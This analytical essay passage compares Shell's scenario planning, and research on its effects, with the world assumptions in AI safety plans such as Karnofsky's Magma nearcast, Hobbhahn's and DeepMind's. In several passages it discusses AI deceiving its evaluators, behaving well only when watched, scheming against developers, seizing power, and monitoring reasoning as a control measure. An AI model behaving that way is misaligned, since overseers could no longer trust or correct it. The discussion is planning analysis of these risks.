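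The oil price collapse of the 1980s led to a similar disagreement. Kleiner describes Newland reciting "Humpty Dumpty" to the managing directors in 1982 to warn them that OPEC was about to fall apart. Jefferson says that Newland and Wack prepared too late, since Shell's European planners had issued a scenario in November 1979 with a price rise and a later fall. Both accounts could be true, because Newland's warning came after that scenario but well before the price crashed at the end of 1985.

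At other times the directors took little notice of the planners' warnings. Wilkinson and Kupers say Shell's top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s, perhaps because the planners wrote too much about the world and too little about energy. Later team leaders responded by interviewing executives at length. One leader, Joseph Jaworski, spent six months on more than 100 interviews, each lasting three or four hours. The interviews helped make the scenarios relevant, but executives sometimes asked for rewrites, which gave them a chance to soften whatever they found uncomfortable.

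Kleiner thinks that if Shell had heeded its own scenarios, it could have avoided some very expensive investments in the 1970s and 1980s, as well as the public outcry in 1995 over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an oil storage platform, in the North Sea. Wack left Shell in 1982 convinced that scenarios alone did too little to change managers' mental models. He spent his last year there travelling in search of something better and came back with a single diagram called "the gentle art of reperceiving". Shell built workshops around it, but they did not catch on.

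Wilkinson and Kupers say that the scenarios about a particular project or country created value by improving decisions, but that the global ones did so "only indirectly". One would expect this, because people who read a scenario about one investment are about to decide on it, while a manager who reads a global scenario has to work out what it means for the next budget.

### Organisations that rejected their scenarios

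Kleiner also describes a failure of his own. At the height of the dot-com boom he helped an internet service provider write four scenarios. Three were about easy success. In the fourth, "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. Kleiner could not get the group to discuss it. Preparing for it would have meant saving cash, spending less and finding customers who would pay soon. The company went out of business, and Kleiner thinks it might have survived if it had done those things.

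The client had a written alternative to its official future but never examined it. The design of the set may have made "Gruel" easier to ignore, because it was the only bleak future alongside three optimistic ones and could look like the outlier. Kleiner concludes that he should have told the client that the bad scenario was predetermined. But he had the benefit of hindsight, and a consultant who treats every alarming scenario as a certainty will often be wrong. Shell's phantom scenarios suggest a better approach. Kleiner could have asked the managers what it would cost to build up some cash if the boom went on for another two years. They could have answered without agreeing that the boom was about to end.

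NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs American human spaceflight, also rejected its scenarios but later adopted some of the ideas in them. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of the episode by Steven González and Loizos Heracleous. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy. A team chosen from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios that allowed for the growth of private and foreign space programmes. In one, the center became an "integrator" that brought NASA together with companies and other countries.

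Many of the center's leaders thought private human spaceflight was unrealistic. At a retreat in 2006 they rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, which kept the center's traditional role. But people there had begun to discuss the integrator idea, and the center later formed partnerships with industry and appointed a chief technologist. The study credits the scenario process with starting this change. That is reasonable, but private spaceflight was also developing in those years, and the leaders might have accepted it without any scenarios. One of the study's authors worked at NASA for more than three decades, so the study has the same strengths and weaknesses as Jefferson's account of Shell.

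An organisation can also accept scenarios, and even publish them, without changing its decisions. Chermack and colleagues describe a study of climate scenarios in the public reports of 24 large Australian companies. Many of the companies treated the exercise as "box-ticking". They said little about their assumptions or how the results had affected strategy, and only some reported concrete changes in investment or risk management. The companies may have done more in private than they published.

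*Scenario planning interventions in organizations*, a paper that compares a successful exercise with a failed one, suggests that what participants say in interviews beforehand may predict which organisations will respond. The warning signs are defending a failing strategy, putting off a hard choice and passing responsibility to someone else. Two cases are too few to establish this, but planners could easily test it on the interviews they already conduct.

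Published cases probably make scenarios look better than they are, because consultants and clients prefer to write about their successes. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* calls such success stories "extremely weak from a scientific standpoint" and recommends studying failures. MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions* describes a scenario that convinced a company's management to invest in retail locations, but treats it as an anecdote.

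### Experiments with students

In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) report finding only three experiments on whether scenarios affect managers' judgement. All three used students as participants, and the two that measured confidence had conflicting results.

In a study published in 1993, Paul Schoemaker had MBA students estimate figures such as a profit margin or market share and give a range around each estimate. After working with scenarios, they gave wider ranges. Since people's ranges are usually too narrow, this looks like an improvement. But Schoemaker had no control group, so the students might have widened their ranges only because they had thought about the questions for longer.

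In the other study, from 1996, Kristine Kuhn and Janet Sniezek asked psychology undergraduates to forecast figures five decades ahead, including world population and the murder rate in Chicago. Students who read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a control group. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the results may differ because only one study had a control group, or because the MBA students knew more about their subject. The studies also measured confidence differently, and a student could give a wider range for a company's profits while feeling surer of the figure in the middle.

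The psychologist Philip Tetlock described a related problem in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). When experts worked through detailed scenarios for a country's future, they tended to raise the probability of each one, until their probabilities for mutually exclusive outcomes added up to more than 100 per cent. The experts most open to other points of view were especially prone to this.

Suppose a planner gives continued growth a 70 per cent chance, a shortage 20 per cent and a glut 10 per cent. After a vivid workshop, the planner's figures are 60, 40 and 30, which add up to 130. Scaled back to 100, they become about 46, 31 and 23. The planner now takes a shortage more seriously, which may have been the aim, but has no new evidence about oil. Shell's planners used detail to the opposite effect in the "three-miracles" scenario, where each added condition made growth look less likely. If the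 same events were told as steps in a plot, each could make the ending more believable.

*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) describes an experiment with 252 graduate management students. Scenario planning reduced framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. Scenario planning also improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just worked hard on an exercise may feel that they decided well.

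In *Overcoming strategic persistence*, Healey and Hodgkinson (2024) measured what people did in a business simulation. Participants played several rounds and eventually had to abandon their old strategy to succeed. Those who imagined different futures for the industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and as a result more likely to switch to the winning one. The exercise helped less if a player had done very well with the old strategy. Because the researchers designed the game to reward switching, the study cannot show whether scenarios also lead people to abandon strategies they should have kept.

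The person running a workshop can also influence its results. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* reports laboratory and field studies with managers, executives and postgraduates. Showing participants real but one-sided views of the business environment beforehand could dramatically change the scenarios they wrote. An opening talk about new technology might do this unintentionally. Newland once described his job as trying "to manipulate people into being open-minded", and the same techniques could presumably steer them towards a particular future.

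### Experiments with transport planners

Phadnis and colleagues studied how scenarios affect people who advise on real investments. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies that were deciding which roads, railways and ports to pay for over the next 30 years. The participants included owners of freight companies, transport executives and government planners. The agencies had invited them for their expertise and told them their advice would count.

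A few days before each workshop, the experts recommended for or against each investment and said how confident they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, keeping a mix of professions in every group. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario and used poker chips to vote on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. The experts then answered the original questions again. In the afternoon, they heard about all the scenarios and answered a third time.

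Seeing several scenarios did not make the experts more or less confident overall. At a seaport, they changed about 70 per cent of their 285 judgements, but their average confidence barely changed, from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent. At a state transport department, they changed 55 per cent of 343 judgements, with no clear shift in confidence. Without a control group, we cannot tell how many of these changes the scenarios caused, because people who rate 15 projects twice in a week will give some different answers anyway.

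The direction of the changes is better evidence. After the morning session at the port, 63 per cent of the changed judgements about investments that suited the expert's scenario had become more favourable, compared with 47 per cent of all changed judgements. For investments that the group considered wasteful, 69 per cent of the changed judgements had become less favourable, compared with 53 per cent overall. The test is a little circular, because the experts' own votes decided which investments counted as useful or wasteful. But it suggests that people's advice moves towards the future they have just spent the morning imagining. The experts at the port were assigned their scenarios by chance, which is a good reason to show people more than one.

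In the third workshop, 27 experts at a federal agency chose how to invest in 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as border crossings and ports. Their options ranged from committing to specific projects to setting aside money and deciding later. The table shows the percentage of their 351 recommendations that went to each option.

| Option | Before the workshop | After seeing all the scenarios |
|---|---|---|
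| 1 (specific projects, least flexible) | 65 | 50 |
| 2 | 15 | 15 |
| 3 | 12 | 23 |
| 4 (money set aside, most flexible) | 7 | 11 |

This is the most practically useful result in the study, but it calls for some caution. The questionnaire told the experts which options were more flexible, and people who have just spent a day thinking about uncertainty may guess that flexibility is the expected answer. The statistical test also treated the 351 recommendations as independent, although they came from only 27 people. Half the recommendations were still for specific projects. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that some experts wanted to start building whatever the future held because American infrastructure was in such poor condition.

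The experts were least likely to change the judgements they had been surest of. After working with one scenario, those at the port changed 37 per cent of the judgements they had called certain, compared with 71 per cent of all judgements. The pattern was the same at the state transport department. The scale may explain part of this, because someone already certain that a project is good cannot move further in its favour.

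### What the histories and experiments support together

The most consistent finding is that scenarios have the least effect on people who are sure of themselves or have done well so far. It appears in the business game, the transport workshops and among NASA's leaders, who had dominated human spaceflight for decades, and it fits Shell's managers in 1971. Each piece of evidence has its own weakness, but neither a quirk in a questionnaire nor an insider's bias could explain both the NASA case and the results of the game. The finding suggests that an official future is hard to dislodge, because leaders often hold one with great confidence after years of success. It may also explain why Wack needed three attempts and had to build part of his case on the judgement of Shell's own explorers.

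When scenarios do change a decision, their most believable effect is to make people more careful about commitments that are hard to reverse. The federal experts became less keen on specific projects, and Jefferson's best examples are plants that Shell did not build. Such caution can help even without an accurate forecast, but a company that delays building through ten years of growth will lose business to rivals that built early.

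Much less evidence supports the claim that companies with scenarios predict better or earn more. Phadnis and colleagues mention a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but successful companies may have more time and money for planning. Most of the experiments also measured what people thought soon after a single exercise, and nobody knows how long the effect lasts. Shell's planners, by contrast, tried to influence the same managers for years.

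A large company could test fairly cheaply whether scenario exercises change its decisions. It could choose at random which subsidiaries go through an exercise this year and which wait until next year, then compare the investments they approve in the meantime. Shell in 1972 would have been well suited to such a test because it had many semi-independent operating companies.

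## What AI safety plans assume about the world in which transformative AI arrives

Consultants find a company's official future by interviewing executives and reading board minutes. AI safety plans are easier to examine because many begin with a list of assumptions, and some include reasons for them. Most of these plans deal with misalignment, the danger that an AI will pursue goals its developers did not intend, and most take the point of view of a single company close to building very powerful AI.

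### Nearcasting

In 2022, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, was trying to decide what would make the arrival of transformative AI go better. Many actions that would help on one view of the future would do harm on another. For example, slowing everyone down makes sense if the main danger is a careless developer, but it could let the wrong people take the lead if it matters most who gets there first. Choosing between these views was hard when transformative AI might be decades away.

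In *AI strategy nearcasting* (2022), Karnofsky asked the strategic questions as if transformative AI will arrive in a world otherwise relatively similar to today's. In one version of this assumption, it arrives soon and comes from methods like those AI companies already use. He adapted the name from FiveThirtyEight's "now-casts", which estimated who would win an election held that day. A now-cast is easier than a real forecast because it doesn't require guessing how the rest of the campaign will go. Karnofsky thought imagining transformative AI appearing today went too far, so he held only the rest of the world roughly constant.

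The comparison with elections makes nearcasting look more reliable than it is. Election forecasters have polls and soon learn the result, whereas nobody has seen transformative AI arrive. A nearcast is more like one of Shell's scenarios, except that it isn't part of a set.

Karnofsky thought a nearcast would give planners a starting point. Once they know what they would do in a familiar world, they can ask which differences would change the answer. He also hoped people would repeat the exercise periodically and learn from how the advice changed. He thought this might teach them more than refining a best guess about AI thirty years away, though he would not call it a "good" feedback loop. Planners can use repeated nearcasts to check whether the advice is stable, but stable advice may still be wrong.

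His other argument was that the sooner transformative AI arrives, the less the rest of the world will have changed, so the nearcasting assumption is most likely to hold when people have the least time to react. Suppose, with invented numbers, that transformative AI has a 20 per cent chance of arriving within five years, in a world like today's, and an 80 per cent chance of arriving later, and that a month of planning today does ten times as much good in the early case because in the later case other people will have time to do the work. The early case then deserves more attention (0.2 × 10 = 2, against 0.8 × 1 = 0.8). On this argument, it can be sensible to plan for transformative AI arriving in a world like today's even if that is unlikely.

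Karnofsky's main reservation was that people may be bad at reasoning about hypothetical futures. He did not think the evidence for this was strong, partly because earlier futurists had not used methods such as putting probabilities on their predictions. He expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects afterwards, and he wanted planners to rely on its robust features and ignore the details, much as one can predict decades of global warming without knowing whether it will rain on a given day next month. He also trusted predictions about what technology would make possible more than predictions about which products people would adopt. This may be why his nearcast is much more specific about the AI than about the society around it.

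### Magma's world

The nearcast follows a fictional company called Magma. Karnofsky took the name and much of the setup from Ajeya Cotra, who had described how a company using current methods could end up with AI systems that seize power.

Magma's leaders have good reason to think that within a year they can build AI capable of automating scientific research. They train it using what Cotra calls human feedback on diverse tasks. Roughly, people give the AI a thumbs up or thumbs down on a very wide range of work, and training adjusts it to earn more approval. An AI trained this way may learn to look good to its judges and behave badly only when it can get away with it. Magma cannot easily check for this because its staff still understand little of what happens inside their models.

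Magma can delay releasing a system by 6 to 24 months to make it safer, without worrying that a competitor will release a similar but less safe one in the meantime. Karnofsky suggests this may be because Magma is well ahead in money, algorithms or talent, or because its closest rivals are about as cautious as it is.

In Karnofsky's scenario, little has changed outside Magma. AI has many new commercial uses and perhaps a substantial effect on the economy, but it cannot yet fully automate research or give anyone a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Economic growth is no more than 30 per cent a year, about ten times the current global rate. This limit is very high, since an economy growing at 30 per cent doubles in less than three years, compared with more than twenty at 3 per cent. Growth of 15 per cent would be within the limit, but few people would call such an economy similar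 to today's. Karnofsky's general statement that changes are "fairly minimal" therefore restricts the scenario more than the growth limit does.

Karnofsky pointed out that these assumptions together imply a fast takeoff. If transformative AI is a year away and the world still looks much as it does now, nearly all the change has to happen very quickly. Even if Magma used the whole 24-month delay, only about three years would separate a fairly ordinary world from the release of transformative AI. He called this a key way reality was likely to differ from the scenario. He expected the real transition to be much faster than most people imagine, but not quite this fast.

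He kept the fast takeoff partly because one momentous decision is easier to think about than many small ones. In a more gradual takeoff, a company might be deciding for the twentieth time in a year whether to release a system slightly more capable, and slightly more dangerous, than those already in use. This difference affects the advice as well as the storytelling, because a company could pause for six months before one major decision but hardly before each of twenty.

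### The follow-up pieces

Four days later, in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022), Karnofsky wrote that deploying Magma's AI might cause a catastrophe ("action risk"), but holding it back might let a less careful company cause one ("inaction risk"). He wanted Magma to build AI safe enough to help reduce the danger from others, for instance by finding and fixing security flaws, doing alignment research, or helping governments monitor one another's projects.

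Magma would need its months of delay to do what Karnofsky wanted, which was to train its AI against situations designed to make it fail and to have AI systems check each other's work. He thought success depended heavily on how cautious the key actors were and on whether AI made big, sudden jumps in ability. By giving Magma time to spare, he had partly assumed that caution.

*Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (2022) adds a second fictional organisation, the IAIA, which tracks AI projects around the world and tries to stop dangerous ones. It could be a private non-profit, a treaty-backed agency, or something in between. Karnofsky acknowledged that nothing quite like it existed, and that he was rather optimistic to assume that Magma and the IAIA both had good intentions and trusted each other.

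Karnofsky divided the story into phases. In the first, Magma is close to transformative AI but has not released it. In the second, it has AI it can reasonably trust and uses it to reduce the risk from others. By the third, there is no longer much danger of misaligned AI taking over, and the world may already be very unfamiliar, although Karnofsky also considers a version in which today's governments still respect each other's borders. He therefore assumed that the world would resemble today's at the start of the transition, but did not claim that this would last.

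Karnofsky had promised to discuss later how reality might differ from the nearcast, including what would change if transformative AI took longer or came from different methods, but he does not appear to have published a piece devoted to this. In January 2023, on his blog Cold Takes, he again recommended starting with the situation closest to today's and then asking how the picture might be wrong. In *Success without dignity* (2023), he mentions two success stories he had written, one with a fairly gradual takeoff and the other with a more abrupt one. The gradual story changes the assumption he had thought least realistic. Both stories still depend on a leading company and a monitoring organisation making many good choices.

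In the same piece, he asks what would happen if the groups working on AI risk hardly grew from then on, and concludes that humanity would still have some chance of avoiding an AI takeover. This usefully tests how much his hopes depended on people responding well, but it doesn't test whether they would hold if transformative AI took a long time to arrive or were trained differently.

In *Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed very soon* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Eli Lifland worked within the Magma scenario but suggested further research on how likely its assumptions were and how Magma's strategy would change if some of them varied. They also warned that "such stories will be taken too seriously".

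Lifland estimated a 25 per cent chance that Magma would avoid an existential catastrophe caused by AI, while Siegmann estimated 56 per cent, even though they had agreed on the company, the training method and the time available. Fixing assumptions about the world around transformative AI makes the discussion more concrete, but evidently leaves the hardest questions about the AI itself open. Lifland and Siegmann also suggested changing the role of Magma's rivals by having leading companies agree in advance to release whichever company's system turned out to be best aligned.

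### Plans published since

In *The Checklist* (2024), Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research group at the AI company Anthropic, gave his personal view of what a company like Anthropic would have to accomplish. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety organisation Apollo Research asked in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) what a company should do if it fully expected to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2027. Josh Clymer's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (2025) is an informal playbook for a responsible developer, for which he reused the name Magma. Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), is the longest of the four.

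These writers mostly define the AI they are planning for by what it can do. Shah and colleagues plan for AI that performs as well as the top 1 per cent of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Bowman uses the term "transformative AI", but he means AI that could replace a person in any job that can be done remotely. Companies could have such a system for months before it changed much outside their offices. Defining AI by its capabilities therefore makes it easier to believe that it will arrive in a familiar world than defining it by its effects would.

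The table shows whether each writer argues for an assumption, states it without much argument, or leaves it off the list.

| Writer | Competitors | Governments | Economy | Pace of change | Training method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Stated: Magma can wait 6–24 months | Stated: little change, later a monitoring body | Stated: growth of 30% a year at most | Stated: transformative AI within a year | Stated: human feedback |
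| Bowman | Not listed | Stated: policy not wildly different | Stated: business not wildly different | Stated: this decade | Not listed |
| Hobbhahn | Stated: nobody stops racing | Stated: no major treaties or laws | Stated: mass automation from about 2028 | Argued: researcher-level AI by 2027 | Argued: today's recipe is enough |
| Clymer | Argued briefly: rivals would not slow down | Argued briefly: little will to coordinate | Not listed | Stated: automated AI research within 3 years | Not listed |
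| Shah and colleagues | Out of scope | Out of scope | Argued: growth may accelerate | Argued: plausible by 2030, without large jumps | Argued: current methods continue |

AI safety plans contain the most discussion of the technology and the least of the society around it, partly because most of them are written by technical researchers for AI companies. But a safety plan also depends on how long a company can wait, and that depends mainly on rivals and governments.

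### Rivals and governments

Karnofsky gave Magma between 6 and 24 months to make its AI safe, while Hobbhahn planned for a company that would accept a delay of at most three months. A company with two years could try a new training method, find that it failed and try another, but one with three months would mostly have to use what it had already prepared. Hobbhahn therefore wanted companies to start work on monitoring and security at once.

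Hobbhahn described his assumptions as conservative. He assumed that nobody would be willing to stop racing, and that there would be no major international treaties or big new laws in the United States or Britain, though governments might make some voluntary commitments compulsory. But he expected the American government and military to protect the leading project, which he thought would almost certainly be in the United States. Such protection would already be a considerable change in how AI companies work.

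Assuming little outside help affects what goes into a safety plan, even though it looks prudent because a plan that works without a treaty should also work with one. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post pointed out that it leaves out work that could make the American government more likely to get involved, or to act well if it did. The commenter thought the assumption was reasonable but far from certain, since governments can change course quickly after a shock, as the United States did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Hobbhahn replied that he would love to see someone write the government-focused version.

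He also noticed an inconsistency in his own plan. He wanted companies to accept up to five times the cost in high-stakes uses to keep an AI's reasoning readable, but a company that refuses to pause for more than three months may also refuse to pay the extra cost.

Clymer's advice depends even more on what rivals and governments do. He recommended that Magma develop its AI almost as fast as it could until AI had made AI software research at least three times faster. He thought earlier systems were probably too weak to pose much extreme risk. He also judged "from current trends" that there would be little political will to coordinate, so a company that slowed down would probably not persuade others to follow. This second reason would weaken if governments became more willing to cooperate, and Magma's haste might then make an agreement harder to reach. Clymer did not rule out such a change,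 and he most preferred a long pause agreed between developers, if they could achieve it.

Shah and colleagues left governance out of their plan, though they called it "equally if not more important" than the technical work. They acknowledged that one careful company can achieve little if a careless one races ahead. For example, if one company blocks people from using its AI to plan cyberattacks and another does not, attackers can switch to the second company's AI. Their approach to misuse also assumes that dangerous abilities will first appear in the most advanced models, built by centralised developers. They noted that this assumption could fail if people learned to assemble dangerous systems from several easily copied parts, because safeguards on any one part would then be useless.

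Bowman expected transformative AI to arrive in a "business and policy and cultural context that's not wildly different from today". By the end of his checklist, when AI is broadly superhuman, he expected governments to be so heavily involved that a company would have few major decisions left to make. He wrote much less about how governments would become so involved, although a company would need to know during that transition who was likely to be directing it.

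*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) describes a plan whose main variable is the government's behaviour. By its account, the AI Futures Project began with a timeline similar to its earlier scenario, AI 2027, in which AI is on course to improve itself rapidly with little control. It then assumed that America had unusual foresight and determination, and described what would happen if the country followed the best course the group could devise. The blog calls the result a wish list, so it would be unfair to criticise the plan for expecting too much of politicians. The plan gives a government that wants to act something to work from, which Hobbhahn's plan was not meant to do.

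Karnofsky's view of rivals also developed. By July 2025 he had joined Anthropic, and in an interview with the 80,000 Hours podcast (2025) he argued that a leading company could reduce risk by developing cheap safety measures that competitors might adopt and by testing policies that regulators could later require. On that view, a company should not treat the behaviour of rivals and regulators as fixed, because it can partly shape it.

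### The economy and the pace of change

Hobbhahn gave the most detailed timetable. He expected AI to do eight-hour engineering tasks reliably in 2026 and to replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027. A year later, companies would have between 10,000 and a million automated researchers, and AI would be able to do roughly every knowledge job. By 2030, billions of superhuman AIs would be part of politics, the armed forces and everyday life. He called this his median expectation, but said even people who predicted slower progress should give it at least a 10 per cent chance and have a plan for it.

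Most of that upheaval comes after the period Hobbhahn was planning for. He mainly wanted to keep the first researcher-level AI secure and make sure it was not scheming (secretly working against its developers). The timetable includes little about how voters, workers or investors might react during 2025 and 2026, when AI would already be doing hours of skilled work at a time. Their reactions could change how much money AI companies have, or how willing politicians are to regulate them, before the critical moment arrives.

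Bowman expected the period in which AI first qualifies as transformative to begin slowly and ambiguously, and he expected AI to be having an immense effect on the world by then. He thought the period might still end abruptly if AI began to improve itself very quickly. He considered his assumptions plausible enough to take seriously, but none of them certain.

Karnofsky assumed that the world would stay similar to the present up to the year before transformative AI. Clymer made a weaker assumption, that Magma's world was similar to the real one only at the start of 2025, when he was writing. Magma's world could therefore change for up to three years before AI automated the company's research, and vastly superhuman AI might follow within another year.

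Shah and colleagues assumed that AI's abilities would not jump by large amounts as long as inputs such as computing power and research effort rose gradually. They called this approximate continuity, and supported it with the historical frequency of sudden jumps in technology and with evidence from AI's progress so far. They thought progress could still be fast in calendar time, because AI might automate research, which would produce more and better AI and speed up research again.

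If human researchers would need two years to produce an improvement, AI researchers working twelve times as fast would produce it in two months. The improvement would be no larger, so developers could still test each step before taking the next, but they would have a twelfth of the time to understand the results. Shah and colleagues therefore expected to hand more of the safety work to AI as well. Their plan can work in a fast takeoff, provided that safety research speeds up along with the rest of AI research.

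In *The first type of transformative AI?*, the research organisation Forethought identifies two beliefs that would justify concentrating on a future in which AI changes little until extremely advanced systems arrive. The first is that progress will be too fast for other important uses of AI to spread beforehand. The second, which is close to Karnofsky's argument about having little time to react, is that people planning today are especially well placed to help in that kind of future. Forethought finds neither belief very compelling, partly because existing AI seems close to being able to bring about important changes. If so, planners would have to prepare for a world that AI had already altered, even if they expected the final step to be fast.

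### How developers train the AI

Karnofsky assumed that AI would still learn by trial and error, using human feedback. Hobbhahn assumed a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, with added tools and a great deal of reinforcement learning, which rewards the system for succeeding at tasks. He had once thought there was about a 30 per cent chance that getting models to use extra thinking time well would be a serious obstacle, but after seeing OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, he concluded that it probably would not be.

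Shah and colleagues defined current methods more broadly, as any approach that uses growing amounts of computing power and data, relies on learning and search, and benefits from more efficient algorithms. Both Karnofsky's and Hobbhahn's versions fit within this definition. A broad definition makes the assumption more likely to hold but less informative, because two systems that fit the definition could need quite different safeguards.

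They gave several reasons to expect these methods to last. The methods have a strong record, their inputs can probably keep growing at about the historical rate until 2030, and no alternative has shown similar promise. A new approach would also have to compete with the expertise and money already committed to the existing one.

They then described two ways they could be wrong. Progress with current methods might stall before AI became dangerous, in which case much of their research would matter less, but so would the risks it was meant to reduce. Alternatively, researchers might switch to a fundamentally different approach. Many of the plans would then be unsuitable, and DeepMind would have to rethink its strategy as a whole. Because the plan names this possibility, DeepMind's staff can watch for it, but the plan does not set out what they would do instead.

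Some planners also assume that safety research will make only modest progress. Hobbhahn expected better versions of existing tools but no major breakthroughs. A 2025 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog similarly considers it unlikely that researchers will understand alignment well enough in time. This is a sensible basis for a plan, since a company cannot count on a breakthrough. It leads both Hobbhahn and the post to favour safeguards that might work even if the AI's goals turn out to be wrong.

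Hobbhahn planned for two outcomes on one technical question. Current models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but he did not know whether future models would still do so in a form that people could read and trust. If they did, he wanted developers to rely mainly on monitoring that reasoning; otherwise, he wanted them to assume that the AI might be scheming and restrict what it could do. He wanted them to prepare both defences, with the second as a backup, and to report early if a model's reasoning became unreadable so that others could change their priorities.

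## Do AI safety plans repeat the official future?

Hobbhahn prepared for both AI whose reasoning people can read and AI whose reasoning they cannot, but for only one kind of government and one kind of rival. Most of the other planners did much the same. Someone who knew Shell's history might say that these planners have their own official future, in which AI changes enormously while the world around it stays roughly as it is.

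As an argument, the charge has four premises:

1. A plan works only if certain features of today's world last until transformative AI arrives.
2. Those features will probably change before then, partly because of AI.
3. People who start from the present adjust too little for such changes.
4. The planners have not worked out an alternative that would show them how much the plan depends on those features.

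If all four are true, an AI company could reach the most dangerous period with a plan for a world that no longer exists.

Nobody seems to have compared AI safety plans with Wack's work at Shell in print, so this argument is a reconstruction, though some writers have made parts of it. Convergence Analysis' *Scenario planning for AI x-risk* recommends testing strategies for reducing existential risk against several futures "rather than banking on a single predicted future", but does not mention Wack or official futures. In a RAND report drafted mostly by language models, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) warn planners against anchoring on "comfortable, seemingly probable futures". But they were urging American agencies to prepare for powerful AI arriving soon, so they probably meant a future in which it is still far away,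 which Karnofsky and Hobbhahn had already rejected.

### Which features the plans need

A nearcast is a conditional statement about the best things to do if transformative AI arrives in a world like today's. A different outcome wouldn't make it false. But Karnofsky also wanted to help people act, including by making grants. Once people commit money and years of work to the advice, they depend on the condition being true as much as the owner of a refinery depended on steady growth.

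Changing a plan's assumptions one at a time can show which ones its advice depends on. The plan hardly depends on Karnofsky's limit of 30 per cent on economic growth, because Magma would still want to train its AI against situations designed to make it fail whether the economy was growing at 3 per cent or 12. It depends heavily on the 6 to 24 months of delay. If Magma had only three weeks, it would have to release an AI it had barely tested or let a rival release one first.

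The other plans also depend on a few features much more than on the rest. Clymer's advice to develop AI almost as fast as possible makes sense only while rivals and governments are unwilling to coordinate. Shah and colleagues would have to rethink their strategy if powerful AI came from a fundamentally different method. The first premise is therefore true, but critics have to say which feature they expect to change, not just that the world will look different in some way.

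Planners can also influence some of the features they need. Convergence Analysis notes that one actor may be able to change a feature of the world that another must treat as fixed. A small research group can do little about whether companies trust each other, but the company with the most advanced AI could offer to delay a release if its closest rivals did the same. Magma could arrange some of its time to wait in this way, and its plan should include that work.

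### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The table compares the main features of Karnofsky's 2022 nearcast with the situation in late 2026 to check how long a world "similar to today's" lasted.

| Assumption in 2022 | Situation in late 2026 | Did it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Magma can delay a release by 6–24 months | Rival companies' public models are close in strength | Doubtful |
| AI cannot yet fully automate research | AI helps with much of the work, but people still direct it | Yes, but AI does far more |
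| AI learns by trial and error, using human feedback | Still trial and error, with more automatic checking | Mostly |
| People can say little about what happens inside a model | Researchers can pick out many of the concepts a model represents | Weaker than it was |
| An AI may behave well only when people are watching | Models sometimes suspect that they are in a test | More realistic than in 2022 |
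| Economic growth stays below 30 per cent a year | Growth is nowhere near 30 per cent | Yes |
| Governments change little before the transition | Some test models before release, but none controls development | Mostly |

The assumption about delay has aged worst. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give scores from an index of AI ability compiled by the research group Epoch AI. In October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 169, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166. A Google model released in early September had scored only 157, so a company can make up a lot of ground in six weeks. In November two companies' models again led the index, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

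Karnofsky gives two reasons why Magma might be able to wait: a long lead and cautious rivals. The scores are evidence against a long lead, but they don't measure how cautious the rivals are. They also cover only released models, and one company might have a much stronger model that it has not announced. But a planner outside that company who assumed a two-year lead would be relying on something no outsider can see.

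Models that anyone can download make delaying a release less useful. On cybersecurity, Mantell and Stewart put the best of these models six or seven months behind the leading companies' models, although some of the scores come from only a few tests. If that gap stays the same and a company holds back a model with dangerous hacking skills for six months, people could download one about as good soon after the delay ends. Shah and colleagues assumed that dangerous abilities would appear first in the most advanced models from centralised developers. That still looks right for cybersecurity, but those developers' lead is short.

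Karnofsky's assumption about research has held in that AI has not fully automated it. By early 2026 AI tools were making programmers and machine-learning researchers substantially more productive, according to an Anthropic document that Sarma and colleagues cite, but people still directed research strategy and came up with new hypotheses. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the company's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Faisal (2026) points out in *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* that Kavukcuoglu did not claim this process runs on its own.

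These two accounts are compatible, because AI can do much of the work of designing and debugging a new model while people decide what to try. Kavukcuoglu was also explaining four Gemini releases between 13 October and 18 November, several months after Sarma and colleagues wrote, so AI's role may have grown by then. Outsiders cannot tell from these accounts how much of the work AI now does.

Epoch AI's tests on its own work show where people were still needed. In October, Mantell and Stewart reported that the leading models did best on well-defined tasks such as coding and data analysis, and fell short at designing informative experiments or interpreting the results. None of the six models that Hong tested in November met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Even so, AI's part in research has changed the problem for a company like Magma. In Karnofsky's story, Magma faces a decisive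 moment when it must decide whether to trust a new AI. A company whose existing AI already helps design and debug the next one has to decide much earlier how far to trust the AI doing the work.

Companies still train AI by trial and error, as Karnofsky expected. They rely less than he assumed on people giving a thumbs up or thumbs down, and more on tasks whose results a computer can check, which is close to what Hobbhahn described in 2025. This matters for safety because an AI can learn to fool either a person or an automatic check, and the remedies may differ.

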